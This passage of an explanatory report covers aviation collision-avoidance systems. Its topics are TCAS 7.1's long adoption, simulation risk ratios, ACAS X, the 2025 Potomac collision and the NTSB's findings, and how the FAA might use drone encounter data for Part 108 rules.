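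Chabert's team ran the new software on radar data from four real encounters, including Überlingen, and it performed better than version 7.0. The team then checked for side effects on more than 1,000 other recorded encounters and found none. American and European organizations then carried out five separate evaluations, one of which used five million encounters designed to be harder than real traffic. Engineers also read the proposed code by hand and found a few significant logical errors.

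The case for the new software depended on how often pilots failed to follow their advisories. If crews always complied, the new software would have been slightly more dangerous than the old, though both risks would have been tiny. In simulations by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US research center, the new version was safer when fewer than about 99% of crews complied. European airlines' recordings over three years showed that about 20% of crews did not respond at all. Around Boston, most pilots failed to respond promptly and correctly. Without these records, engineers could reasonably have assumed that trained airline pilots would comply, and kept the old software.

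The two corrections became TCAS version 7.1. *TCAS II version 7.1*, an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, gives the dates of the standard. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1332/2011* (2011) sets out the dates of the European mandate, and EUROCONTROL's *ACAS II Bulletin No. 14* (2012) gives ICAO's later deadline.

| Date | Step | Time since the prediction |
|---|---|---|
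| Early 2000 | Engineers predict the reversal fault and draft a correction | |
| January 2001 | Near miss off Yaizu | 1 year |
| July 2002 | Überlingen collision | 2½ years |
| July 2004 | Chabert reports on an improved correction | 4½ years |
| March 2008 | US and European standards bodies agree on version 7.1 | 8 years |
| December 2011 | The EU makes it compulsory | Nearly 12 years |
| March 2012 | EU deadline for new aircraft | 12 years |
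| December 2015 | EU deadline for existing aircraft | Nearly 16 years |
| January 2017 | ICAO deadline for existing aircraft | Nearly 17 years |

Proving the fault and agreeing on a standard took about half of the 16 years, and making the standard compulsory and installing the software took the other half. In 2008, Chabert and Drévillon compared 15 possible schedules. They described January 2011 as probably a late date to begin installing it, and December 2013 as a late date to finish. The EU's actual deadlines were later than both.

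### From recorded tracks to a risk ratio

Collisions are too rare for engineers to have tested version 7.1 by waiting for the number to fall, so they simulated encounters instead. The simulated traffic has to resemble real traffic, so they built it from recorded tracks:

1. Analysts search radar data for pairs of aircraft that came close. For each pair they extract details such as altitude, speed, rate of climb and the angle between the two paths.
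2. They fit a statistical model to these details, including how they depend on one another. For example, aircraft at higher altitudes tend to fly faster. The result is called an encounter model.
3. A computer draws starting positions and speeds from the model, then uses it to generate how each aircraft moves from one moment to the next. It can produce millions of encounters that never happened but plausibly could.
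4. It simulates every encounter twice, with and without the avoidance system.

Dividing the chance of a near midair collision with the system by the chance without it gives the risk ratio. A ratio of 0.1 means that the system prevents 90% of them, on balance. "On balance" matters because a system can also cause near misses. In terms of the paired simulations,

risk ratio = (near misses not prevented + near misses caused) ÷ (near misses prevented + near misses not prevented)

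The Amazon simulations counted collisions instead of near misses. The better method prevented 955 collisions, failed to prevent 25 and caused nine, so its ratio was (25 + 9) ÷ (955 + 25), or 3.5%. The other method, which steered directly away from the predicted passing point, had a ratio of 8.3%. It prevented almost as many collisions (947) but caused 48. Most of the difference between the ratios therefore came from the collisions that the methods caused, which a regulator would not learn from the ratios alone.

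Dangerous encounters are so rare that most of a random sample would be uninformative. Engineers can instead simulate a dangerous type of encounter 100 times as often as it occurs and count each result as one-hundredth of an encounter. This gives the same average with far fewer simulations, if the engineers know which types are dangerous.

Simulations also have to include the pilots' responses. In a model of US traffic, the risk ratio for version 7.0 was 2.3% when both crews responded after the standard five seconds and 9.7% when one crew ignored its advisory.

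Zeitlin and colleagues report risk ratios for encounters in which one of the two crews ignores its advisory.

| Who ran the simulation | Encounter model | Version 7.0 | With the new reversal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE | United States | 9.7% | 8.1% |
| MIT Lincoln Laboratory | European | 23.1% | 20.2% |
| MIT Lincoln Laboratory | ICAO | 42.2% | 32.0% |
| European team | Resembling the United States | 12.6% | 9.1% |
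| European team | European | 19.0% | 16.8% |
| European team | ICAO | 11.0% | 7.0% |

The new rules reduced the risk in all six comparisons, but the estimates for the old software range from 9.7% to 42.2%. Two teams used the ICAO model, a blend of US and European traffic, and the paper does not explain why one got a ratio almost four times the other's. Simulations therefore seem much more reliable for comparing two versions of a system on the same encounters than for estimating how safe either version is. A company that advertises a risk ratio should have to state the encounter model and pilot assumptions behind it.

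### When the mix of traffic changes

A risk ratio can become wrong even if the software doesn't change. Suppose a drone meets two types of aircraft, and each encounter has a 0.004 chance of a near miss if the drone does nothing. The avoidance system cuts this to 0.0004 for the first type, which broadcasts its position, and to 0.0024 for the second, which does not. In the encounter model, 80% of encounters are with the first type, but the drone's logs later show an even split.

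| Mix of encounters | Chance without the system | Chance with the system | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% first type, 20% second | 0.004 | 0.8 × 0.0004 + 0.2 × 0.0024 = 0.0008 | 0.20 |
| 50% of each | 0.004 | 0.5 × 0.0004 + 0.5 × 0.0024 = 0.0014 | 0.35 |

The system performs as well as before against each type of aircraft, but it lets through 75% more near misses than the company had estimated. The actual figure may be higher, because the drone probably fails to log some aircraft that do not broadcast.

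In this example, both types are equally dangerous if the drone does nothing. In general, analysts must weight each type's risk ratio by its share of the near misses that would happen without the system. A type that makes up few of the encounters can therefore account for most of the result.

Hot-air balloons did this in the Amazon simulations. They made up 13% of the encounters but 566 of the 980 collisions that happened when the drone did not maneuver. The drone avoided all but one of those 566. Callari and colleagues counted every simulated encounter equally, without adjusting for how common each type of aircraft is, and they also give a result for each type:

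| Other aircraft | Collisions without a maneuver | Collisions with the better method | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloons | 566 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Helicopters | 234 | 16 | 6.8% |
| Aeroplanes | 118 | 12 | 10.2% |
| Ultralights | 62 | 5 | 8.1% |
| All | 980 | 34 | 3.5% |
| All except balloons | 414 | 33 | 8.0% |

Most delivery drones will meet few balloons. In a city without balloons, the overall ratio of 3.5% would make the system look more than twice as good as it is. A regulator should ask for the ratio for each type of traffic, then combine the ratios using the traffic recorded where the drones will fly.

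### How radar data shaped ACAS X

By the 2000s, TCAS's hand-written rules were producing too many needless alerts in busy airspace. Two-thirds of all resolution advisories in Europe were instructions to slow a climb or descent, mostly issued when an aircraft was about to level off 1,000 feet from another. The rules were hard to adjust without side effects, so researchers proposed a system that would calculate when to alert. The FAA began supporting its development in the early 2010s.

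The result was ACAS X, which uses a table of penalties. A computer builds the table by starting from the moment of a possible collision and working backward. For each combination of altitudes and climb rates one time step earlier, it calculates where each advisory would probably lead and adds up the expected penalties, then repeats this for each earlier step. The calculation allows for the other aircraft changing its vertical speed at random and for the pilot responding late.

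Working backward can produce sensible behavior that nobody wrote into the rules. If another aircraft is at almost the same altitude but still some way off, the best choice may be to wait until it is clearer whether that aircraft will pass above or below. In a simplified example from Katz and colleagues, the table also gives no advisory when a collision is too close for climbing or descending to prevent it. A regulator that collected only alerts would have no record of this most dangerous kind of encounter.

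The designers used radar data mainly to test the table. Researchers built new encounter models from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. The designers then spent 15 months alternately running simulations and adjusting the system. They also had years of broadcasts from TCAS units in service, which showed where ordinary traffic patterns were triggering needless alerts.

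In test flights, the developers found problems that the simulations had missed. They flew 279 planned encounters and used the results to correct the collision-avoidance system and the simulator. Airline pilots then flew with the system across the United States for nine months, which led to changes in the traffic alerts and in the software that tracks other aircraft.

Katz and colleagues say that the monitoring data let the developers "dramatically reduce" unwanted alerts, but they give no figure for the reduction and no risk ratio for ACAS X. They cite simulations in which TCAS reduced the risk of collision about eightfold if one aircraft had it, and about 62-fold if both had it and both crews responded. The FAA's view that ACAS X protects airliners equally well with fewer advisories is therefore plausible, but these accounts don't show how large the improvement is.

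ACAS X should be easier to correct than TCAS. Manufacturers had to translate TCAS's rules into their own code, but they can update ACAS X by loading another table. They still need regulators' approval, which took up much of the time spent on TCAS version 7.1. EU law has accepted the airliner version, ACAS Xa, as an alternative to TCAS 7.1 since 2025.

### Replaying an encounter without the maneuver

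Encounter models describe traffic in general. To find out whether a particular maneuver helped, an analyst can replay the real encounter without it:

1. Take the recorded tracks of both aircraft and find the moment when the maneuver began.
2. From then on, replace the track of the aircraft that maneuvered with the path it would otherwise have flown. A delivery drone's planned route supplies this path. It is harder with an airliner, because the crew may have been about to level off or turn.
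3. Keep the other aircraft's track as recorded, and calculate the new closest point of approach.
4. Repeat this many times, shifting both tracks within their margins of error. The result is a range of distances and a chance of a near miss.

The third step assumes that the other pilot would have done the same thing either way. At Yaizu this was clearly untrue. The DC-10's pilots pulled up just before the aircraft passed each other because they could see the 747 descending toward them. If the 747 had climbed, they would have had no reason to pull up, but a replay using their recorded track would still show them pulling up.

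In that case the error hardly matters. Investigators found in a flight simulator that if the 747 had followed its advisory, it would have been at about 37,800 feet at closest approach. The aircraft actually passed each other some 2,000 feet lower, so a pull-up of a few hundred feet would not change the conclusion.

The other pilot's reaction matters much more when the distances are small. In the invented drone encounter, the drone descends 30 meters to avoid a helicopter that would have passed 20 meters above it. If the helicopter also climbs 15 meters, they pass 65 meters apart. If the helicopter pilot was climbing anyway, they would have passed 35 meters apart without the drone's maneuver. If the pilot climbed because they saw the drone move, then without that maneuver the helicopter might have stayed level and passed only 20 meters above the drone.

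By the usual vertical limit of 100 feet (30 meters), the drone's maneuver prevented a near midair collision if the pilot climbed in response to it, but not if the pilot would have climbed anyway. More precise tracks would not show why the pilot climbed, so the analyst should give both results and ask the pilot if possible.

When both aircraft have TCAS, removing one aircraft's maneuver can change the other's advisories. The analyst then has to simulate both systems and guess how the second crew would have responded to an instruction they never received.

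Callari and colleagues avoided the problem by simulating pilots who never notice the drone. The UK Airprox Board's cases suggest this is often realistic, but the simulation leaves out pilots who see a drone and turn, possibly in the same direction as the drone.

### Certifying a system that keeps changing

A regulator approves a particular system for particular conditions, and a small change to either can undo the evidence for it. Callari and colleagues repeated their simulations with only 15 meters of room above and below the drone's route instead of 30, and the ranking of the two methods reversed:

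| Room to maneuver | Steering away from the plane of the two flight paths | Steering away from the predicted passing point |
|---|---|---|
| 30 meters in every direction | 3.5% | 8.3% |
| 30 meters sideways, 15 meters up or down | 12.7% | 8.8% |

The first method usually moves the drone up or down, so its performance drops more when there is less vertical room. An operator could easily reduce that room by moving a route closer to rooftops or a height limit. The software would still be the version the regulator approved, but its risk ratio would more than triple.

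Both methods use simple geometry that an engineer can check by hand. The detector that supplies their data is harder to assess. The simulations replaced it with a statistical model that had the real detector's success rate at each distance and its typical errors in locating aircraft. If Amazon changed the detector, these statistics would be out of date and Amazon would have to run the simulations again.

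Certification is harder when part of the system is a neural network, software that learns its behavior from examples. Researchers have trained networks to imitate the ACAS X table while using less memory. Such a network may give a different answer from the table in some rare situation that nobody tests. Other software can check certain properties of the network for every possible input. It might prove, for instance, that the network always advises climbing when both aircraft are level and the other one is below.

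Such proofs are valuable, but they cover only the properties that somebody thought to check. TCAS 7.0 also met its specification, but the specification was wrong. Engineers can reduce this risk by having a program search for the most likely ways the system could fail, a method that Katz and colleagues call adaptive stress testing. Some researchers have gone further and had a network learn, by trial and error in simulation, when to alert. Katz and colleagues describe these methods as "often brittle" and say that learned systems will need new certification processes.

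### Tuning away useful alerts

Needless alerts distract pilots and lead them to ignore the system, so designers have good reason to remove them. But a useful alert usually looks needless afterward. Suppose an alert reduces the chance of a near miss in a certain type of encounter from 4 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. In 996 of 1,000 such encounters, there would have been no near miss even without the alert, and the crew will probably think it was a nuisance.

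A system like ACAS X decides whether to give these alerts by comparing penalties. If the penalty is 1,000 points for a near miss and one point for an alert, the alert is worthwhile in this type of encounter because it reduces near-miss penalties by three points on average. If the designers respond to complaints by raising the alert penalty to five points, the system will stop giving the alert. Over 100,000 such encounters, this would result in 100,000 fewer alerts and 300 more near misses.

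Before TCAS was widely introduced, trials led its designers to raise the height below which it does not give certain alerts. In January 2025, a regional jet about to land in Washington, D.C. collided with an Army helicopter at a height where TCAS gives no resolution advisories. Katz and colleagues say that TCAS performed as intended, and they argue for extending collision avoidance to helicopters with a new version, ACAS Xr. Alerts at lower heights would not be a simple fix, because an instruction to descend near the ground can itself cause a crash. But the accident shows that encounters in which a system is designed not to alert also need monitoring.

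Learning from logs could make the problem worse. If a drone turns away from a helicopter early enough, the log shows two aircraft passing safely apart. If engineers label an alert as needless whenever the aircraft ended up far apart, they would train the software to stop giving alerts that worked. They should base the labels on replays of the encounter without the maneuver, and keep uncertain cases marked as uncertain.

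Before switching to a version with fewer alerts, a company could also run it silently alongside the old one for a few months. The old version would stay in control, and the company would log every alert that the new one left out. Engineers could then replay those encounters and look for any that would have ended in a near miss without the alert.

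## Why do reports sometimes change the rules and sometimes not?

Reports of the reversal fault in TCAS led to a new rule, though it took nearly 16 years. Monitors were searching for that particular fault, they compared its risk with a tolerable rate, and the European Commission could make the correction mandatory. Pilots, controllers and radar also recorded close passes between helicopters and airliners around Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport for years, but the FAA left the helicopter route where it was until a collision in January 2025 killed 67 people.

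### The steps from a report to a rule

Several things have to happen before a report changes anything:

1. Somebody records the event, with enough detail to match it with others.
2. An analyst combines the reports, allows for the amount of traffic and looks for a pattern.
3. A named person or office takes responsibility for the pattern.
4. The risk passes a threshold at which that owner has to act, or explain in writing why not.
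5. Somebody with the authority to change the equipment, the route or the rule does so.
6. Somebody else checks whether the change worked.

The FAA has an official process for the first two steps. According to the FAA's *ENR 1.14 Air Traffic Incidents*, local offices investigate every near midair collision report and send the data to headquarters. Staff there analyze it and develop safety programs and recommendations, but no one is obliged to act on a recommendation.

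Whether a recommendation is followed depends heavily on who receives it. After two midair collisions in 2015, one in South Carolina and one in California, the NTSB asked the FAA and three companies that run control towers to use those accidents in controller training. All three companies had done so by 2019. The FAA replied that its training covered similar incidents, and in 2022 it said it did not intend to include these two. The NTSB could only mark the FAA's response "unacceptable". It recounts this exchange in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), its final report on the Washington accident.

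### Close passes near Reagan National

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter was flying south along the Potomac on Route 4, a charted helicopter route. A PSA Airlines regional jet was about to land on runway 33, and its approach crossed the river. The helicopter crew twice told the controller that they had the jet in sight and asked to keep clear of it by eye (visual separation). The aircraft collided about 278 feet above sea level.

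The helicopter was above the route's 200-foot limit, but even a helicopter at 200 feet over the east bank would have been only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal glide path, and the gap shrank farther out over the river. The route had no defined side boundaries.

The NTSB found evidence of earlier close passes in many places. This table converts its averages to yearly figures.

| Evidence from around the airport | Who had access | Period | Events | Per year |
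|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports of close calls with helicopters | Airlines and an FAA data-sharing program | 2020–2024 | 85 | 18 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports of the same | FAA and the program | 2011–2023 | 26 | 2 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports of the same | FAA and the program | 2013–2024 | 90 | 8 |
| FAA near midair collision database, all aircraft | FAA, and the public until 2021 | 1987–2021 | 30 | 1 |
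| Reports to NASA of close calls with helicopters | Public | 1988–2024 | 33 | 1 |
| Resolution advisories (RAs) set off by helicopters, from airlines' flight data | Airlines and the program | 2021–2024 | 78 | 20 |
| Traffic alerts set off by helicopters, from the same data | Airlines and the program | 2021–2024 | 5,328 | 1,330 |
| Radar: airliner and helicopter within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet vertically | FAA and the program | 2021–2024 | 15,214 | 4,680 |
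| Radar: aeroplane and helicopter within 500 feet, on two helicopter routes | FAA | 2018–2025 | 348 | 67 |

These counts overlap and measure different things, so they can't be added. The radar data doesn't show whether the crews had each other in sight, though many presumably did. The radar counts also depend on who does the counting. Price (2026) explains in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that the first estimates of close passes conflicted with later ones, and that the NTSB set up a group to document the data. The average for passes within 500 feet implies that the data covers only about 62 of the 86 months in its period.

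Still, radar detected about 67 passes a year within 500 feet (the last row), while the FAA's own near-miss database gained about one report a year, so anyone relying on that database would have thought close passes were rare.

### Why nobody acted

Part of the problem was that people relied on the rate of RAs, which could not show the danger. Between 2020 and 2025, the airport looked safer than average, with 13.9 RAs per 10,000 flights nearby compared with 21.7 nationally. It ranked 114th of the 257 airports that the FAA tracked. But TCAS gives no RAs below about 900 feet, and the jets crossed Route 4 well below that. Analysts in the FAA's data-sharing program noticed RAs near two bridges, but they could not see the pattern closer to the runway. TCAS still gives traffic alerts at lower heights, but about half of the airliners using the airport were not set up to record them.

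The FAA also had software that scored every encounter by how close the aircraft were, how close they would get and how fast they were closing. Between June 2022 and May 2025, it flagged 874 encounters around the airport for review. According to the NTSB, reviewers classified none of them as near midair collisions, even though pilots and controllers reported several close calls in those years. The reviewers mostly checked whether controllers had followed the rules, which was a poor test because two aircraft using visual separation can pass very close without anyone breaking a rule.

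Each of the other organizations saw only part of the problem:

- PSA required its pilots to report RAs but not traffic alerts. It had no access to the FAA's radar counts, and the shared airline data reached it three to six months late.
- The Army had no program for monitoring its helicopters' flight data. Defense Department policy required one, but nobody had funded it. Its near-miss system contained no reports from around the airport.
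- The pilots' and controllers' unions helped to review voluntary reports, but did not identify a heightened risk of collision there.
- Most helicopter operators did not know that their aircraft were setting off RAs, because nobody told them. One operator changed its procedures once it found out.

The Army had no program for checking flight data. Radar data from the 13 months before the accident shows that 260 of the 523 helicopter flights on that stretch of Route 4, about half, exceeded the height limit at least once. A basic check of flight data would have found this.

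After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, controllers at the airport formed a working group on helicopters. The group understood the danger and proposed moving or eliminating that part of Route 4, and did so again in later years. Members told investigators that senior managers never explained why they did not adopt the proposal. The group also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because hotspots are "associated with ground or surface movement" and were not in the specification for that kind of chart.

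The controllers had collected the evidence, analyzed it and proposed a solution, but they had no authority to move the route, and the managers who did were not required to reply. FAA rules required a yearly review of helicopter charts, which might have forced a decision, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had done one for Washington.

Fear of punishment seems to have mattered less. Some FAA staff were afraid of retaliation, and one safety specialist would not speak to investigators until she retired. But the airport's controllers said they were comfortable filing reports, and they filed about 40 a year on all subjects. More reports would probably not have helped much if nobody had to act on them.

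There was also no agreed limit on the number of close passes. The radar data could have been used to estimate the risk roughly. If two aircraft collide when their centers pass within 50 feet of each other, and passes are spread evenly over a circle with a radius of 500 feet, then (50 ÷ 500)², or 1%, of passes are collisions. At 67 passes a year, that would be 0.67 collisions a year if no pilots looked out for other aircraft. If pilots prevent 95% of them by eye, about 0.034 a year remain, or one every 30 years.

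The 50 feet and the 95% are both guesses. If pilots prevented only 90%, the estimate would be one every 15 years. But if the FAA had been required to make an estimate like this, somebody would have had to decide whether that risk was acceptable.

### What the NTSB recommended

The NTSB issued 50 recommendations in January 2026. According to the letters that the NTSB (2026) sent to each recipient, the main ones about safety data were:

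- The FAA should define a "close proximity encounter" objectively and publish a database of these encounters and their locations.
- The FAA should promptly notify everyone involved in a near midair collision or an RA, while the data still exists.
- The Transportation Department's inspector general should audit how air traffic facilities share data, and the FAA should correct what the audit finds.
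- The Army should monitor its helicopters' flight data and ask its pilots what keeps them from reporting.

The public database is probably the most important of these recommendations. An airline, a helicopter company or a journalist could use it to find a dangerous place and ask what the FAA was doing about it. A single definition would also make it possible to compare airports. But none of the recommendations sets a level of risk at which the FAA must act, so the FAA could still leave a well-documented danger uncorrected.

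Prompt notification would help the people best able to make small changes quickly. Analysts could confidently identify the other aircraft in only 123 of 366 RAs near the airport between 2023 and 2025. Of those, 56 involved helicopters, nearly all belonging to police forces or medical services. The other aircraft gets harder to identify as time passes, so a notice sent a year later may never reach the right operator.

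### What the FAA and Congress have done

The FAA acted quickly once the NTSB pressed it after the accident. On 11 March 2025 the NTSB urged it to close the dangerous part of Route 4 whenever jets used runway 33. Three days later the FAA removed that part of the route from its charts altogether. The airport's controllers had been asking for something similar for more than a decade.

In March 2026 the FAA also suspended visual separation between helicopters and aeroplanes around busier airports. Controllers must now use radar to keep them a set distance apart. AIN's *FAA Progresses on NTSB Recs in Midair Investigation, but Much To Do* (2026) reports that Bryan Bedford, the FAA's administrator, credited a data analysis for this decision. He told senators that the problem before the accident had been "a failure to translate that data into action", not a shortage of data.

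The FAA's response on data sharing is less definite. The Air Current, an aviation news site, reports that the FAA told the NTSB in May 2026 that it was creating new ways to share data on near midair collisions. Many of the FAA's other replies promised only to review or evaluate a recommendation. The inspector general planned to begin the audit by September 2026.

The FAA counted seven recommendations as fully addressed in May. In December, Daleo (2026) reported in *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation* that 47 of the NTSB's 50 recommendations were still open. The counts differ partly because the NTSB closes a recommendation only after it has judged the response. This is a good reason to have someone other than the responsible agency check the result.

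Congress has moved more slowly. The Senate passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025 and the House passed a rival bill, the ALERT Act, in April 2026. Negotiators announced a combined bill on 7 December 2026, but neither chamber had yet voted on it. Walsh (2026), in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, lists its main provisions:

- Aircraft that must already broadcast their position by ADS-B must also carry ADS-B In, which receives other aircraft's broadcasts, by the end of 2031.
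- Military aircraft lose their exemption from broadcasting on routine flights.
- The FAA must review helicopter routes nationwide.
- An independent panel must examine how the FAA manages safety.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) had separate sections on close proximity encounters and on notifying those involved. Walsh's account of the combined bill mentions neither, so it is unclear whether that bill kept them.

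ADS-B In shows how long a recommendation can go unadopted. The NTSB first recommended requiring it in 2008. A 2012 law required the FAA to start writing a rule, which the FAA planned to finish in 2022. Congress repealed that law's requirement in 2018, before the FAA had proposed a rule. The FAA then rejected narrower versions in 2023 and 2024 because it considered its existing rules adequate. If the bill passes and everyone meets the deadline, the ADS-B In requirement will take full effect 23 years after the NTSB first recommended it.

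Simulations of the accident suggest that ACAS Xa, the new airliner system, would have given the jet's crew a traffic alert about eight seconds sooner. They would still have received no RA, because ACAS Xa has the same height limits as TCAS. When the simulations allowed RAs down to 300 feet, the risk of a near midair collision fell by more than 90%. The House bill would have given the FAA 180 days to evaluate lower limits. The combined bill calls for a plan to advance ACAS X.

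### Did drone data shape Part 108?

The FAA collects monthly reports that include data on drone encounters, partly, it says, to inform rulemaking. The public record shows that operational data had some influence on Part 108, the proposed rule for drone flights beyond visual line of sight, but it doesn't show any influence on the section about avoiding crewed aircraft.

GAO describes several sources that the FAA drew on. In 2022, an advisory committee of aviation and drone groups recommended requiring BVLOS drones to carry detect-and-avoid equipment. In 2024, the FAA tested portable ADS-B transmitters for aircraft without an electrical system. It also collected data in North Texas, where several drone companies make deliveries in the same area and share their flight plans to keep their drones apart.

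The North Texas data had a traceable effect on the proposal, in which the FAA concluded from it that the industry can run many parts of a drone traffic system by itself. But the data covers drones avoiding other drones whose operators have agreed to a common standard. It is of little use for judging whether a drone will detect a crop duster whose pilot hasn't agreed to any standard.

GAO's account of the proposal mentions neither the monthly encounter reports nor the BEYOND test program. The FAA may have used both without publishing the results. But if the encounter reports had shown that drones rarely meet aircraft that do not broadcast, the FAA would have had good reason to cite them in support of the proposal. The reports also omit much of what the FAA would need, such as locations and undetected aircraft, so they may not have been useful enough.

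The 2024 tests of portable transmitters complicated a proposed policy. The proposal would let a pilot keep the right of way over drones by carrying an inexpensive device that broadcasts the aircraft's position. The tests found that the signal weakens depending on where the device is mounted, which way it points and how the aircraft is built, and that these losses can multiply. A pilot might therefore assume that drones can detect the aircraft when some cannot. The FAA could address this by setting a minimum signal strength measured outside the aircraft.

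GAO mainly criticized the FAA's planning. The FAA wants every aircraft to share its position electronically by about 2035, but its public roadmap for detect and avoid had no milestones after 2026. GAO recommended that the FAA assign clear roles, estimate costs and set technical milestones, and the Transportation Department agreed. The FAA had a goal but had not settled who was responsible for reaching it, which was also the difficulty with Route 4.

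### Must drones detect aircraft that do not broadcast?

Encounter records could help settle the most heated dispute over Part 108. The proposal would let drones rely on ADS-B alone away from busier airports and the most densely populated areas. It would also give a drone that broadcasts its position the right of way over a crewed aircraft that does not.

Pilots' groups object to relying on ADS-B alone. GAO interviewed four groups that represent private pilots, helicopter operators, builders of experimental aircraft and crop dusters. In a 2023 letter to the FAA, general aviation groups argued that every drone should be able to detect aircraft whether or not those aircraft broadcast their position. Gliders, balloons and ultralights often have no electrical system to power a transmitter, and hills can block the signal from aircraft that do have a transmitter. Some pilots refuse to broadcast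 because they do not want the authorities or the public to track them.

The right-of-way rule adds to the concern because pilots can give way only to drones they know about. In nearly all the drone cases that the UK Airprox Board could fully evaluate, the pilot never saw the drone. The drone's broadcast might not help, because small drones use Remote ID, which the FAA designed to let police identify drones, not to warn pilots. One study found that the range of Remote ID transmitters varies greatly, and that some that meet the FAA's standards are too weak to give a pilot time to avoid the drone.

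Drone companies generally told GAO that ADS-B is the most effective way to detect the aircraft that use it. They gave fewer reasons for leaving out other sensors, but one company pointed out that extra equipment makes a drone heavier and so more dangerous if it hits something. GAO interviewed Wing, Zipline and Skydio, among others, but does not attribute these views to particular companies. The weight argument is reasonable, but it depends on how much weight a sensor adds and how many collisions it prevents. A sensor that adds 2% to a drone's weight and prevents half of its collisions would clearly be worth carrying.

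Amazon's delivery drone already uses cameras to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position, with good results in simulations. This shows that a delivery drone can carry such a system, but not that a smaller company could fit one to a lighter drone at a reasonable cost.

Government officials have partly supported the pilots' groups. FAA officials told GAO that a second kind of sensor would still work if someone jammed or faked GPS signals. In December 2025, Transportation Department officials went further and said that ADS-B alone is not a reliable way to detect and avoid other aircraft. This is hard to reconcile with a proposal that would let many drones rely on it, unless the FAA thinks aircraft that don't broadcast are rare enough where those drones would fly.

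The FAA's monthly form has some of the fields needed to determine whether these encounters are rare. Operators enter their flight hours and which kind of sensor, if any, identified each aircraft. In principle, an analyst could count the encounters that only cameras, microphones or radar detected and divide by the hours flown.

Most BVLOS waivers rely on ADS-B, but a drone with only an ADS-B receiver can't log aircraft that don't broadcast. Suppose ten companies each fly 10,000 hours, and each company's drones encounter 90 aircraft that broadcast and 30 that don't. Eight companies have only receivers. The other two also have cameras, which detect 60% of the non-broadcasting aircraft.

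| | Broadcasting aircraft logged | Non-broadcasting aircraft logged | Apparent share not broadcasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight companies with receivers only | 720 | 0 | 0% |
| Two companies with cameras as well | 180 | 36 | 17% |
| All ten | 900 | 36 | 4% |
| True figures for all ten | 900 | 300 | 25% |

A regulator that combined all the reports would conclude that only 4% of encounters involve non-broadcasting aircraft, when the true share is 25%. Reports from the two companies with cameras would give a closer estimate, and the regulator could correct their count of 36 by dividing it by 0.6 to get 60. But somebody would first have to measure the cameras' 60% detection rate with radar or test flights.

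Another problem is that the form has a column for what identified the aircraft but none for whether the aircraft was broadcasting. If a camera spots a helicopter before the receiver picks up its signal, the company might reasonably enter "non-cooperative sensor". The FAA could fix this by adding a column for whether the drone ever received a broadcast.

Once the FAA knew the rate, it could estimate how many near misses a detection requirement would prevent. In the example, drones meet 30 non-broadcasting aircraft per 10,000 flight hours, or 3,000 per million. If 0.4% of those encounters became near misses, there would be 12 near misses per million flight hours. Cameras that detect 60% of the aircraft could prevent at most about seven of them. The FAA could then compare that benefit with the cost and weight of the cameras, separately for farmland, suburbs and routes near helipads.

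The combined bill in Congress would do little to settle this dispute. It would require ADS-B In only on aircraft that must already broadcast, so a crop duster that doesn't broadcast now could stay undetectable. Pilots still wouldn't see most drones on ADS-B In, because small drones are generally not allowed to transmit by ADS-B. The tighter military exemption would help a little by making more Army helicopters detectable.

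### Ways to act on the evidence

Even with good evidence, a regulator needs a suitable way to make a change. The FAA has at least four, which differ mainly in how fast they work and how many operators they reach.

| Tool | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Revised industry standard | A design fault that many manufacturers share | Takes years, and regulators must then adopt it |
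| Changed permit condition | A problem with one company, drone or route | Other companies may never hear about it |
| Staged expansion | A new kind of operation with little history | Evidence from an easy area may not apply to a harder one |
| Scheduled review of a rule | A rule that depends on uncertain assumptions | People skip the review if nobody checks |

Standards are slow because many organizations must agree on them. Agreement on TCAS version 7.1 took eight years. A version of ACAS X for helicopters is now also waiting for a standard. In simulations of the Potomac accident, it reduced the risk of a near midair collision by more than half, but nobody could buy it because the standard was unfinished. The NTSB therefore asked RTCA, the standards body, to finish the standard, and asked the FAA to require the equipment afterward.

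Permit conditions can change much faster than rules. If a drone's log shows repeated encounters near one helipad, the FAA could within days require the company to move the drone's route. This works for a local danger, but if the cause is a software fault, the FAA also needs to look for other drones with the same software.

Staged expansion lets a company earn permission for more flights. For example, the FAA might allow a company to start with 20 drones and expand once it has shown that near misses occur less than once per 10,000 flight hours. If there were no near misses, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 flight hours, or just over six months with each drone flying eight hours a day. A company could also pass the test by failing to detect other aircraft, so the FAA would need to check a sample of flights with radar.

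A scheduled review is most useful when a regulator has to write a rule before the evidence is complete, as the FAA does with Part 108. The FAA could adopt its limited requirement for detecting non-broadcasting aircraft and collect two years of suitable data. It would then have to extend the requirement or publish its reasons for not doing so. But a deadline isn't enough on its own, as the neglected reviews of Washington's helicopter charts show.

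The combined bill handles this better for the military exemption from broadcasting. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026), the FAA must review the exceptions every year, the inspector general must audit the FAA's oversight, and GAO must compare how often agencies used the exemption before and after the change. A drone rule could use the same arrangement, but with GAO comparing encounter rates.

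### Does reporting delay action or burden small firms?

One objection to more reporting is that it gives an agency an excuse to wait. An official who doesn't want to make an unpopular decision can ask for another year of data. Some of the FAA's replies to the NTSB look a little like this. For instance, according to The Air Current, the FAA will decide whether to change the number of arrivals allowed at Reagan National only after an analysis in 2027.

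Rule changes are sometimes delayed for reasons other than the evidence. AIN reports that Bedford did not want to start on one approach to ADS-B In while Congress might choose another. The FAA can also act first and study the matter further later, as it did when it suspended visual separation under a temporary notice that it intends to make permanent. A regulator can do the same with drones by restricting a dangerous route at once and lifting the restriction if later data shows it was unnecessary.

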